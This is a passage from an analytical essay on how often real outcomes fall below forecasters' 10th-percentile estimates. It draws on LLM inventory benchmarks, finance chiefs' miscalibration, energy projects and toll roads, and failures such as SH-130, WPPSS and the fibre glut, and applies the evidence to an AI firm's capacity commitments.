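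*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and measured how strongly each one anchored on average demand. A score of 0 means the model placed the best order, and a score of 1 means it ordered the average. The Duke students scored 0.64 at the high margin. GPT-4o scored between 0.9 and 1, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did not anchor at all. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 1.4, which means it adjusted from the average in the wrong direction. A prompt that encouraged slower, more deliberate thinking cut Qwen-2.5's score from 0.70 to about 0.26.

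Language models did much better in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), where their orders clustered tightly around the best one, while people's orders varied widely from round to round. The studies may disagree because they used different models or worded the instructions differently. A firm can't assume that a model will order well without testing it on the task.

The models that Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested are all old now. More recent studies of other tasks have had mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that advanced large models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, but answer questions about preferences more like people do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with similar models that don't. The reasoning models were no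 less biased in any of the four families tested. Most of the models' errors were in the opposite direction to people's, but anchoring was an exception.

A firm can have the model or its managers describe demand, then use a formula to calculate the order instead of letting the model choose it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that the best approach combined standard inventory mathematics, a language model's knowledge of the context, and human judgment. The formula removes the pull to centre, but the quality of the order still depends on the quality of the forecast.

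### What finance chiefs call a one-in-ten chance

The best-known evidence about managers' forecasts comes from Duke University's quarterly survey of finance chiefs. Respondents predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, over the next year. They also give a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return will be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it will be higher. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecast, so the return should fall between them 80% of the time.

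*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011. The return fell inside the range only 36.3% of the time overall, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns were 42.2 points apart.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the survey to 2017 and found that finance chiefs had got worse at setting ranges. Since late 2011 the return had landed inside the range only 24% of the time. The ranges were far too narrow, but the forecasts were not optimistic on average, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%.

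The number of forecasts makes these results look more precise than they are. Everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the years they predicted overlapped. The 2013 result is therefore based on about a decade of stock-market history, including the crash of 2008. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited responded, and they may differ from those who didn't.

Some of the returns that missed the range were above it, and surprises on that side don't threaten a firm that has planned for the low end. If half the misses were below the range, returns fell below the stated 10th percentile about 32% of the time. The real split could be quite different, especially after 2011, when the market mostly rose.

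A more serious limitation is that the finance chiefs were forecasting stock returns rather than their own firms' demand. They know their order books and customers, so they might reasonably give a narrower range for their own sales than for the stock market. But they may also have less data, because a firm selling a new product has only a few years of sales, while decades of stock returns are available.

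The evidence on firms' own prospects is mixed. Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs' ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects were also very narrow compared with how much their firms' returns on capital had varied. Those who were overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their projects too. But Boutros and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bloom and others that used a US Census Bureau survey, where firms gave distributions for their own employment and input costs. The distributions were generally coherent and similar to historical data.

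Overconfident finance chiefs also worked at firms that invested and borrowed more. Investment rose in the years after one took the job, though Ben-David and colleagues could not show that overconfidence caused the increase. If it did, the firms most likely to misjudge their 10th percentile would also commit the most money based on that estimate. Boutros and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Barrero, which found that miscalibrated managers can lower the value of their firms.

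### The running example with a mistaken 10th percentile

Suppose the firm in the running example commits $20 billion because its forecasters call that the 10th percentile of demand, but it is really the 25th. With no cash, its chance of insolvency is 25% instead of 10%. If it repeats the mistake every year and the years are independent, its chance of failing within five years is 76% instead of 41%.

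How a wrong forecast affects a firm with a cash buffer depends on the kind of error. The forecasters might have had the right median but made the range too narrow, like the finance chiefs, or made the range the right width but put the whole forecast too high.

| | Forecast is right | Range too narrow | Whole forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| True median | $31.6bn | $31.6bn | $25.5bn |
| True 10th percentile | $20bn | $13.2bn | $16.1bn |
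| Chance of insolvency with a $20bn commitment and no cash | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| With $5bn in cash | 1.8% | 14% | 7% |
| With $10bn in cash | below 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Average shortfall if demand is below $20bn | $2.9bn | $6.0bn | $3.6bn |

When the range is too narrow, the error grows towards the tail. With no cash, the firm is two and a half times as likely to become insolvent as it expected, but with $5 billion in cash it is more than seven times as likely. A firm that thinks its buffer has made failure very unlikely may therefore underestimate its risk by a larger factor than a firm with no buffer. Its creditors also lose about twice as much when demand falls below $20 billion.

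If the range is too narrow, even a firm that commits only $15.8 billion and has no cash faces a 15% chance of insolvency instead of 2.6%.

This error is milder than the finance chiefs' error. If a forecaster's stated 10th and 90th percentiles are really the 25th and 75th, the stated 80% range contains half of all outcomes, whereas the finance chiefs' ranges contained about a third. If the firm's range were too narrow by the same factor as theirs, its chance of insolvency with a $20 billion commitment would be about 33%.

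### Feedback and recalibration

Finance chiefs learn from their mistakes, but slowly. Boutros and colleagues followed people who answered the survey repeatedly. When the return fell outside someone's range, that person's next range was almost 15% wider. The average range before a miss was only 12.3 percentage points, so this added about 2 points, when the range needed to grow by 28 to reach the historical width. At 15% a time, that would take about nine misses.

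In practice the response faded. People widened their ranges by 3 points after their first miss, but by the ninth they didn't widen them at all. The people with the narrowest ranges relative to the risk, who most needed to change, widened them by only 3.2% after a miss. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who hold a belief strongly treat each surprise as weak evidence against it.

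A firm could instead correct the forecasts itself. If demand has fallen below its forecasters' stated 10th percentile a quarter of the time, it can use a lower figure as the 10th percentile. In the example where the range is too narrow, the true 10th percentile is $13.2 billion. The forecasters would call this the 0.7th percentile and expect demand to fall below it less than once in a century.

But a firm needs a long record to know how large a correction to make. Suppose it has 20 independent annual forecasts and acts if demand fell below the stated 10th percentile at least five times. Accurate forecasters would meet that threshold by chance about 4% of the time. Forecasters whose stated 10th percentile was really the 25th would meet it only 59% of the time. Few firms have 20 years of comparable forecasts, and an AI company has far fewer.

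### Combined forecasts and outside data

Asking several forecasters helps if the firm combines their answers correctly. Suppose one forecaster expects median demand of $25 billion and another expects $40 billion, and both use the same spread as the running example. Their 10th percentiles are $15.8 billion and $25.3 billion, which average to $20.6 billion. But if the firm thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, the chance of demand below $20.6 billion is 16%, and the 10th percentile of the combined distribution is $18.2 billion. Averaging the two low figures ignores the disagreement between the forecasters.

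Combining forecasts cannot correct a mistake that every forecaster makes. Boutros and colleagues report that none of the 280 finance chiefs who answered the survey in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return.

Data from outside the forecaster's judgment can reveal such a mistake. The fashion manufacturer that Fisher and Raman studied changed its styles every year, but the spread of demand for similar styles hardly changed, so past sales were a good guide to the uncertainty about new styles. *LLM-SAA* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model. The model receives the sales records of 100 other items for comparison and states the average and spread of weekly demand for a pair of H&M trousers.

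The finance chiefs could easily have looked up how much the stock market usually moves in a year, but only about 3.5% of their ranges were as wide as past movements implied. So a firm that wants its 10th percentile to reflect past experience probably has to start from the historical range and ask its forecasters to justify any narrower one.

That requires a history of similar cases. Lenders to wind and solar farms can compare a new project's forecast with the results of many earlier projects. A fast-growing AI company has very few earlier cases for comparison.

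## Oil, wind and solar projects: how often results fell below the low forecast

Before energy companies develop an oil field or build a wind or solar farm, they usually make a central forecast of its output and a low forecast, set at the 10th percentile. Wind and solar developers call the low forecast P90, while the oil studies described here use the term P10. Anyone with the production records can later count how often output fell below the low forecast.

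### How lenders use the low forecast

A wind or solar farm often borrows much of its cost and repays the loan by selling electricity. The interest and repayments due each year are its debt service. Lenders compare this with the cash the farm has left after running costs:

coverage ratio = cash available for debt service ÷ debt service.

At a ratio of 1.00, the farm can only just make its debt payments. Lenders usually start from the P50, or median, forecast and require a ratio above 1.00, according to Solargis' *How PV yield uncertainty impacts project engineers, investors and banks*. They may also require reserve accounts or restrict dividends, according to Power Magazine.

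Suppose a solar farm sells its electricity at a fixed price, earns $20 million a year at median output and costs $4 million a year to run. Its output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the median, which puts the P90 6.4% below the median and the P99 11.6% below. The lender requires a coverage ratio of 1.35 at P50, 1.20 at P90 and 1.00 at P99. These ratios are assumptions for the example. The table also shows a farm with twice the standard deviation.

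| Case | Required ratio | Cash available (5% deviation) | Largest yearly payment | Cash available (10% deviation) | Largest yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.35 | $16.0m | **$11.9m** | $16.0m | $11.9m |
| P90 | 1.20 | $14.7m | $12.3m | $13.4m | **$11.2m** |
| P99 | 1.00 | $13.7m | $13.7m | $11.3m | $11.3m |

The lender allows the smallest of the three payments. For the more predictable farm, the P50 test sets the limit, and $11.9 million a year would repay a $128 million loan over 18 years at 6% interest. For the less predictable farm, the P90 test sets the limit and reduces the loan to $121 million. A lender would offer both farms the same loan if it used only the P50 test, but if it used only the P90 test, it would lend the more predictable farm more than $128 million and leave less room for a mistake about the median.

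In these terms, Amodei's rule is a coverage ratio of at least 1.00 at the 10th percentile. The more predictable farm could then borrow $159 million, with a 10% chance in any year that revenue would not cover the payment. With a loan that met the lender's tests, the farm would miss a payment only if output fell more than 21% below the median. That is almost impossible under the forecast, so a lender that uses a P90 case is accepting a risk of default far below 10%.

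### One-year and ten-year P90s

The 5% standard deviation in the example combines two kinds of error. The weather varies from year to year, with a standard deviation *V* of 3%. The forecaster's model of the site and equipment may also be wrong, with a standard deviation *M* of 4%. Sunny and cloudy years partly cancel out over time, but a modelling error affects every year. If the weather in each year is independent, the standard deviation of average output over *N* years is

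σ = √(*V*²/*N* + *M*²),

and the P90 is P50 × (1 − 1.282σ). Chaudhari, Campanelli and Juarez (2026), in *Why Nominal is not P50*, describe spreadsheet formulas of this kind as the basis of financial projections worth billions of dollars.

In the example, the one-year P90 is 6.4% below the median and the ten-year P90 is 5.3% below. If weather were the only uncertainty, the gaps would be 3.8% and 1.2%. The ten-year figure is useful to an owner who cares about average returns, but a farm could meet it and still miss a payment in a cloudy year. A lender that expects a payment every year therefore needs the one-year figure.

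Like correlated demand, modelling errors make bad years cluster. The farm has about a 34% chance of falling below its one-year P90 at least once in ten years, compared with 65% if the years were independent. But a farm that falls below that level in its first year has a 42% chance of doing so again in the second. Campanelli and Chaudhari (2025), in *Mitigating Model Bias in Conjunction with Variability-Driven Financial Risks*, warn that the usual formula combines both errors into one number, which hides this difference.

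*An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties* (Lee and Fields, 2021) describes contracts that let the buyer of a wind farm's electricity leave if output over two years is too far below the P50. If the chance of this is 1% in each two-year period, and the periods are treated as independent, the chance of it happening at least once in a 20-year contract is 16.5%. The true figure would be lower because the periods overlap and modelling errors persist.

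### Oil fields

Norway has an unusually complete record because oil companies must give the government low, mean and high forecasts of a field's output when they decide to develop it. *Production Forecasting*, by Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, uses these confidential forecasts for 56 fields that Norway approved between 1995 and 2017. The forecasts for 32 fields were complete enough to compare the range with output over the first four years. Output was below the low forecast at 59% of those fields. About 30% of the fields produced less than half the mean forecast.

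The study may overstate how narrow the companies' ranges were. Bratvold and colleagues calculated each four-year range by adding the variances of the yearly forecasts, which treats the errors in different years as independent. A reservoir that produces less than forecast in one year will probably do so for several years, so a company that accounted for this when combining its own forecasts would have had a wider range.

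Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, mostly avoided this problem by using the companies' own forecasts of cumulative output. They also studied more fields, 71 that started production between 1995 and 2020. The results were somewhat better but still poor.

| | Accurate forecasts | Bratvold and colleagues, first four years | Nesvold and Bratvold, after two years | Nesvold and Bratvold, after four years |
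|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low forecast | 10% | 59% | almost 60% | about 40% |
| Between low and high | 80% | 31% | under 30% | about 50% |

The share of fields below the low forecast never dropped under 25% in the first ten years. Average output caught up with the mean forecast after about a decade, but by then companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and invested heavily in better ones, often by drilling extra wells. The original forecasts did not include that spending. The recovery would also have come too late for a company with large debts due in the third year.

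Both studies counted from the date each field actually started producing, so late starts did not affect the results. In Bratvold and colleagues' data, 69% of projects started late, and the average delay was 202 days. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) included the delays and found that more than 70% of fields were below the low forecast after two years. But delays explained only about 23% of the value lost over the first four years, and the rest came from low output after production began.

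Research on probabilistic oil forecasting grew rapidly after 1995, but Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts at the end of the period they studied were as poor as those at the start.

### Wind farms

Wind forecasts have a much better record. Lee and Fields reviewed more than 150 sources and found that forecasters used to overestimate output, but that their average error had been shrinking towards zero. A 2018 study of American wind farms still put the overestimate at 3.5% to 4.5%.

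The review may make the trend look slightly better than it was, because when a study reported several errors for the same year, the review used the one closest to zero. Individual forecasts also remained imprecise. In the 15 studies that reported a spread, the errors had an average standard deviation of 6.6%.

Lee and Fields examined the P50, so their review doesn't show how often wind farms fell below their P90. Setting the median slightly too high can make such shortfalls much more common. If a forecaster correctly estimates a standard deviation of 6.6% but sets the median 4 percentage points too high, output will fall below the stated P90 about 25% of the time, rather than 10%.

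### Solar farms

Solar farms fall short more often than they should, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. The largest comparison, *Plant-level performance and degradation of 31 GWDC of utility-scale PV* (Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues, 2022), covered 631 American plants. In their first full year, 61% produced less than a computer model predicted, with a median gap of 2.1%. The researchers used their own model and actual weather data, so the result doesn't directly test the forecasts that lenders saw.

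More recent figures for those forecasts are worse. *Quantifying Losses and Failure Rates in Large-Scale PV Fleets* (Fregosi, 2026) reports that plants produce 5% to 8% less than the P50 in their financial projections. In the loan example, a plant with that shortfall would produce about its P90 in an ordinary year. Fregosi works for EPRI, a non-profit research institute, but the estimate relies partly on reports from the insurer kWh Analytics.

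In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo presented a study of 32 projects, which McIntosh summarises in *Tackling uncertainty in energy yield forecasts*. Ten performed at roughly P90 levels, when only about three should have. If the forecasts were accurate and the projects' errors independent, the chance of ten or more such results would be less than one in a thousand.

Those results excluded losses from equipment downtime and from curtailment, which happens when the grid can't take all the electricity a farm could produce. The average shortfall was 6.5% with only curtailment excluded and 3.6% with both excluded. Such corrections help engineers find the weak part of a forecast, but a farm has to repay its loan from the revenue on electricity it actually sells. McIntosh also describes ten Australian solar farms that produced a median of 13% less than forecast in 2019 and 2020, even though almost all had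 more sun than expected. Much of the error came from curtailment that the forecasts had left out.

The insurers' figures are similar to the bank's. projectfinance.law's *Overestimation of solar output* cites kWh Analytics' 2020 estimate that the average shortfall was 6.3% after adjusting for weather, and more than 10% for the worst quarter of projects. According to a Bank of America summary, P90 outcomes occurred about one year in three. An insurer may have a commercial interest in showing that forecasts are unreliable, but the engineering firm DNV also found a shortfall when it tested its own forecasts. DNV's *Addendum to the 2019 Solar Energy Assessment Validation Study* reports that projects produced 3.1% less than forecast, after adjusting for weather.

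The gap can widen as a plant ages. Most of the power contracts in an earlier review by Bolinger and colleagues assumed that output would decline by 0.5% a year. The actual average was 1.2%, which would leave output 6.8% below the level those contracts assumed after ten years. Newer, larger plants declined by about 0.7% a year, the same as the median in Fregosi's data.

### Optimistic averages and narrow ranges

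An average forecast can be too high because forecasters make honest mistakes, such as concentrating on the details of their own project and ignoring how similar projects turned out. They may also deliberately exaggerate to get a project approved. Bratvold and colleagues suspected exaggeration because optimism seemed to increase after oil prices fell, when projects needed higher forecasts to look profitable.

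That evidence is weak because it comes from comparing oil prices with a smoothed trend in forecasting errors, and two smooth curves can easily appear related by chance. In *Field Features*, which had about twice as many usable fields, Nesvold and Bratvold tested 16 possible predictors, including the oil price two years before approval. None of their models could predict which forecasts would be too optimistic.

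The forecast ranges were too narrow as well as too optimistic. When Nesvold and Bratvold lowered all the oil forecasts to remove the average optimism, fewer fields fell below the low forecast but more rose above the high one, so the share outside the range hardly changed. In the Australian solar data, the 10th percentile of results was 11.3% below the median, but for half the projects, the forecast gap was 6% or less.

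McIntosh, who runs a company that makes solar forecasting software, blames two shortcuts. Forecasters leave out uncertainties that are hard to estimate, such as curtailment, and they usually assume that the rest are independent and follow bell curves. Under that assumption, uncertainties of 8% and 6% combine to 10%, because 8² + 6² = 10². If the two errors always moved together, the total would be 14%. Some solar uncertainties are linked, since sunny years, for example, tend to be dry, so more dirt builds up on the panels.

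Losses can also be lopsided. A plant can't be in working order more than 100% of the time, but a serious breakdown can stop it for months. In one set of American projects, the median plant was available about 98% of the time, but the average was closer to 97%.

### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Forecast errors on individual projects may not cancel out across a lender's portfolio, because many solar farms use the same forecasting methods. Bolinger and colleagues note that standard models work in hourly steps, so they miss short bursts of sun that produce more power than a plant's equipment can handle. Losing that excess power can reduce real output by 1% to 4%. Uneven ground, which the models also represent poorly, can reduce it by another 1% to 2%.

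Suppose a lender finances 100 equal solar farms, each with a modelling error that has a standard deviation of 4%. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the whole portfolio is 0.4%. If part of the error is common to all the farms, with a standard deviation of 3%, and the rest is independent, the portfolio figure is 3.0%, and adding more farms would barely reduce it.

### Choosing the projects with the rosiest forecasts

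Results can fall short of forecasts even when every forecaster is honest and every range is the right width. Suppose a developer has ten possible sites that would each produce 100 units. The forecasts are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 units. The developer builds on the site with the highest forecast.

The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 107.7 on average, so the developer should expect output to fall 7.7 units short of it. Each forecast had a 10% chance of a P90 above the site's true output. Because the developer chose the site with the highest forecast, its P90 is too high whenever any of the ten is, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Decision analysts call this effect of choosing the highest forecast the optimizer's curse.

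The effect is smaller when sites differ in true output, because a high forecast then partly reflects a better site. If true output varies between sites as much as the forecasting errors do, the chosen site produces less than its P90 forecast about 40% of the time.

Selection may affect the oil studies because they include only fields that companies chose to develop. Bratvold and colleagues argued that bad luck could not explain the shortfalls because the errors went mostly in one direction, but selection would produce the same pattern even without delusion or deceit. Nobody can tell from these records how much selection contributed, because they contain no results for rejected fields. However, selection can't easily explain why so many fields were above the high forecast after Nesvold and Bratvold removed the average optimism.

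A company can correct for these errors without knowing how much each one contributes. Nesvold and Bratvold built a simple forecast from the production histories of 19 abandoned fields, and it was much better calibrated than the companies' own forecasts. They also calculated how far to adjust the companies' figures, and found that the stated low forecast for output over the first five years was more than twice as high as it should have been.

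Such corrections can go out of date. When Nesvold and Bratvold estimated them from fields that started by 2013 and applied them to later fields, too many still fell below the corrected low forecast.

### From uncertain output to uncertain demand

Lenders' margins can absorb much of the error in solar forecasts. Suppose the true median output of the more predictable farm in the loan example is 8% below the forecast, and its output varies twice as much as expected. With the $128 million loan, the farm has about a 10% chance in a given year of earning too little revenue to make a payment. The chance rises to 56% with the $159 million loan that Amodei's rule would allow.

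The same margins protect a firm much less when its demand is hard to predict. The 10th percentile is only 6.4% below the median for the solar farm, compared with 37% for the AI firm in the running example. If that firm needed a coverage ratio of 1.20 at the 10th percentile, its limit would fall from $20 billion to $16.7 billion, and its chance of insolvency with no cash would fall from 10% to 3.7%. But if its range was too narrow and its stated 10th percentile was really the 25th, the chance would be 17% even with the lower limit.

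Wind and solar forecasters can use decades of weather records, and many farms sell electricity at prices fixed in advance. A company with a new product has neither advantage, and a mistake about how fast demand is growing gets larger each year instead of averaging out. Oil fields are a closer comparison because each reservoir is different and companies learn much about it only after paying to develop it. Even so, Norwegian oil companies can check a forecast against dozens of earlier fields.

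Misjudging curtailment is the solar forecasting error most like misjudging demand. A solar farm can get as much sun as forecast and still lose sales because the grid has too much solar power at midday. *PV Project Decisions* (2026), from the international solar research programme IEA PVPS, recommends that developers include the growing risk of curtailment from the earliest stages of design and financial planning. Developers can't estimate that risk from weather records alone, because it depends partly on how many other solar farms connect to the same grid.

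## Toll roads, power plants and fibre networks that overestimated demand

A toll road earns money only if drivers choose to use it, so its traffic record is a better guide to uncertain demand than a wind farm's output. Researchers have compared forecast and actual traffic on more than a thousand road projects. Planners can calculate a low case from the errors in those forecasts instead of asking a forecaster for one.

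### How far traffic fell short

The best-known figures come from Robert Bain's study of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels for the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (Harvey, 2019) reports that the ratio of actual to forecast traffic in the first year averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.26. By the fifth year the average had risen only to 0.80, so owners could not count on traffic catching up with the forecast.

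Bain (2009), in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts*, compared these toll roads with other roads to separate ordinary prediction error from optimism bias. The results had a similar spread in both groups, which he attributed to ordinary prediction error, but those for toll roads leaned towards overestimates, which he attributed to optimism (World Bank, *Understanding Traffic Risk*, 2022). British data on 55 toll-free roads show the same pattern, with an average ratio of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.22 (Bain, *Travel Demand Forecasts*, 2016).

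Forecasts for other roads may be less precise than this comparison implies. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013), by Bent Flyvbjerg and co-authors, reports forecast errors with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across 183 road projects. Half of those forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, about equally often too high and too low.

Toll-road forecasts may be too high because companies compete for the right to build and run the road. The company that expects the most traffic can offer the best terms, so an unusually high forecast tends to win, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. IJGlobal's *US toll roads struggle to allocate traffic risk* describes American contracts that bidders won mainly because their forecasts were extremely aggressive. In Australia, Bain found that the losing bidders' forecasts clustered at around half the winner's.

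*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that honest optimism can't be the main reason for inflated infrastructure forecasts, because forecasters would have learned from their mistakes and become more accurate. But in an auction, even bidders who had learned to forecast accurately would need to lower their forecasts, because the most optimistic bidder tends to win.

### Reading a low case from past errors

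Suppose a planner has a forecast of 40,000 vehicles a day for a new toll road. If the ratios in Bain's sample follow a bell curve, their 10th percentile is 0.77 − 1.28 × 0.26, or 0.44. The planner's low case is therefore about 17,500 vehicles a day. Even if the planner could remove the average optimism, the spread would still put the low case at about 26,700.

The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also known as NCHRP Report 934, uses a method that doesn't require a bell curve. Quantile regression draws a separate line through past results for each percentile:

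actual traffic = α + β × forecast traffic.

The 5th-percentile line is the one whose α and β minimise a total penalty. A road with traffic below the line adds 19 times as much to the penalty as a road the same distance above it, so about one road in twenty falls below the best line. This is the newsvendor problem with a critical ratio of 1/20.

In the National Academies' example, a forecast of 40,000 vehicles has a 5th percentile of 25,000 and a 20th percentile of 32,000, so the 10th percentile would be about 28,000. The underlying data come mostly from toll-free roads in the United States and Europe, so they don't reflect the optimism of toll-road bids.

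Forecasters' own low cases are usually much higher. Bain gives the example of an Australian toll road for which a consultant's P90, or 10th percentile, was only 10% below the main forecast after 30 years. If that road resembled the ones in Bain's sample, its traffic had about a 69% chance of falling below the P90. For an Italian road, another consultant's P80 was 6% below the main forecast after 18 years, even though the model behind it matched existing traffic only to within 10%.

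| Basis for the low case | 10th percentile for a forecast of 40,000 vehicles a day |
|---|---|
| Consultant's P90, 10% below the main forecast | 36,000 |
| Mostly toll-free roads, US and Europe | about 28,000 |
| Toll roads worldwide | 17,500 |
| Australian toll roads | 8,700 |

The last row uses a sample of Australian toll roads whose traffic averaged 45% below forecast. The row assumes the same spread as Bain's. The choice of comparison group can matter more than the choice of percentile. For toll roads worldwide, planning for the 5th percentile instead of the 10th would lower the figure from 17,500 to 13,700, still well above the Australian 10th percentile.

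Estimates based on past data can also give impossible results in the tail. The National Academies' report uses the example of a new motorway opening in ten years with a forecast of 50,000 vehicles a day, and gives a 20th to 80th percentile range of 45,000 to 54,000. But its published coefficients put the 5th percentile at about 45,300, above the 20th at about 44,500, which is impossible. The method fits a separate line for each percentile, so the lines can cross, and the data included few new roads.

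The same data give more sensible results for ordinary projects. In *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy*, Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021) estimated that if a five-year forecast for an existing main road was 30,000 vehicles a day, actual traffic would be between 19,000 and 36,000 nine times in ten. Across all 1,291 projects, traffic on the median project was 6% below forecast.

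Much of that shortfall came from one recession. Projects that opened between 2008 and 2014 had 8.2% less traffic than forecast on average, but after an adjustment for unemployment during the recession, they would have had 1.9% more than forecast. A lender with many roads opening in those years would have seen most of them fall short at the same time.

### A Texas toll road

The southern section of State Highway 130 runs for 41 miles between Austin and San Antonio. A private company agreed to build it and run it for 50 years in return for part of the tolls. The project cost $1.33 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Banks lent $686 million, the federal government lent $430 million, and the owners put in $210 million.

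The banks hired their own traffic auditor. On such projects, the auditor tests the company's forecast and gives lenders a more cautious view. Any low case the banks used was presumably still far above actual traffic. The road opened in October 2012. Revenue in the 2013 financial year was about 60% below the original forecast, and the rating agency Moody's expected it to be 70% below the next year, according to The Texas Tribune (2014).

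The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2016 (The Texas Tribune, 2016). It owed more than $1.6 billion and turned the road over to its lenders, according to ENR's *When toll road traffic flows fall short*. The owners lost their stake, and the banks and taxpayers held claims on a road that earned far less than expected. Streetsblog USA's *Private toll road backed by $430 million in federal funds goes bust* (2016) reported that this was the third private toll road with this kind of federal loan to go bankrupt or need restructuring.

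The lenders could have known that such a shortfall was possible. The National Academies note that Standard & Poor's published its toll-road results between 2002 and 2005, before the lenders agreed to the loans. In that sample, about 8% of roads would earn 40% or less of their forecast revenue if revenue varied like traffic.

A 10th-percentile rule based on those results would have limited the debt to what the road could repay from 44% of its forecast revenue. The lenders would have risked much less money or refused to finance the road. But the rule might not have prevented a default, because revenue of 40% and then 30% of forecast would still have been too low. To get through those two years, the company would also have needed cash equal to about 18% of a year's forecast revenue, ignoring running costs.

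### Nuclear plants in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System built power stations for public utilities in the American north-west. In the 1970s it began building five nuclear plants. In June 1976 Donald Hodel, who ran the federal agency that sold power to the region's utilities, warned them that the agency might not be able to meet their power needs by mid-1983, according to Financial History (2022). Utilities agreed to back the last two plants, and the Supply System sold $2.25 billion of bonds to finance them.

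The rapid growth that planners had predicted never came, and the Supply System cancelled the two unfinished plants in 1982. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, blames faulty forecasts, poor management and huge cost overruns.

Small errors in a growth forecast can make most of a building programme unnecessary. Suppose planners build for demand growth of 5% a year over ten years, but demand grows by 2% a year. Total demand ends up only a quarter lower than they expected, but about 65% of the new capacity is unused.

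The utilities also had little independent evidence. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the federal agency had helped small utilities forecast their demand, contributed to the regional forecast and then defended it. A small utility that compared its own forecast with the regional one might therefore have found that they agreed because the agency had helped produce both.

The utilities had promised to pay for a share of the plants' capacity whether or not they needed the power. In April 1983 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* described a tentative rescue plan that was unlikely to win approval. In June the state's supreme court ruled that many of the utilities had lacked the legal power to make that promise. They refused to pay in August, and the Supply System defaulted, according to Financial History. By then the date of the predicted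 power shortage had arrived. According to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*, bondholders eventually recovered about ten cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of around $2 billion.

A 10th-percentile rule would have helped the utilities only if their forecasts had included much slower growth. The rule also assumes that a firm knows what it will owe, but these plants cost far more than planned. Even a perfect demand forecast would not have revealed the danger to the bondholders, because they were relying on contracts meant to protect them from weak demand.

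### Fibre networks and the hundred-day myth

In the late 1990s, executives, journalists and officials often said that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks partly because they believed it, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic was growing fast, but only by about 100% a year.

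Over two years, traffic grows fourfold if it doubles every year and almost 160-fold if it doubles every 100 days. A company that planned two years ahead on the second assumption, when the first was correct, would therefore have expected about 39 times the actual traffic.

In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper that cited UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. Odlyzko explained in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on the internet. Other people repeated the figure without producing data to support it.

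Planning for the 10th percentile could not have made up for a median forecast that was 39 times too high. If the forecast were lognormal, its 90th percentile would have to be about 1,550 times its 10th for the 10th to match the true level. Nobody would make a forecast that wide, and a company that did would have no reason to build. Measuring traffic would have been far more useful than widening the range.

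Even a company with an accurate traffic forecast could fail. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, based its business plan on demand doubling each year, and demand grew at roughly that rate. But it wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get fibre, ships and permits. Companies that expected much faster growth built competing cables, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, wiping out its shareholders.

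The company's forecast of total traffic was right, but it also needed to forecast the revenue it could earn from its share. If 12 companies each build enough to serve a quarter of the market, total capacity is three times demand, even if all of them have forecast the market perfectly. A company will miss this risk if it applies a percentile rule to the size of the market. Applying the rule to its own revenue requires it to estimate how many rivals will build.

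### Carmakers and the chip shortage

Planning for low demand can also be very expensive. When car sales collapsed in spring 2020, many carmakers cut their orders for computer chips because they expected a long slump. Sales recovered within months, but by then chipmakers had promised much of their capacity to electronics companies. New chip factories take years to build, so carmakers had to stop production lines. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce carmakers' output that year by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion.

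Reduced orders caused only part of the chip shortage. A factory fire, a winter storm and the pandemic itself also cut supply. But the carmakers had little reason to plan for low demand. Suppose a car needs $500 of chips and earns $5,000 of profit. A missing set of chips costs the carmaker $5,000 and an unused set costs at most $500, so the critical ratio is about 0.91, and the carmaker should order enough chips for the 91st percentile of demand. It could do this without much risk of insolvency because chips are a small part of its costs.

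The road accounts for nearly all of a toll-road company's costs. Both firms face uncertain demand and a long wait for new capacity, but planning for the same low percentile of the demand forecast would protect the toll-road company from bankruptcy and cost the other firm billions in lost sales.

### The missing cases

The chip shortage is unusually well recorded because it stopped factories. Most forgone sales have no such visible effect. A company that builds too little may still report a good year, and a lender that declines to finance a road rarely finds out how much traffic the road would have carried.

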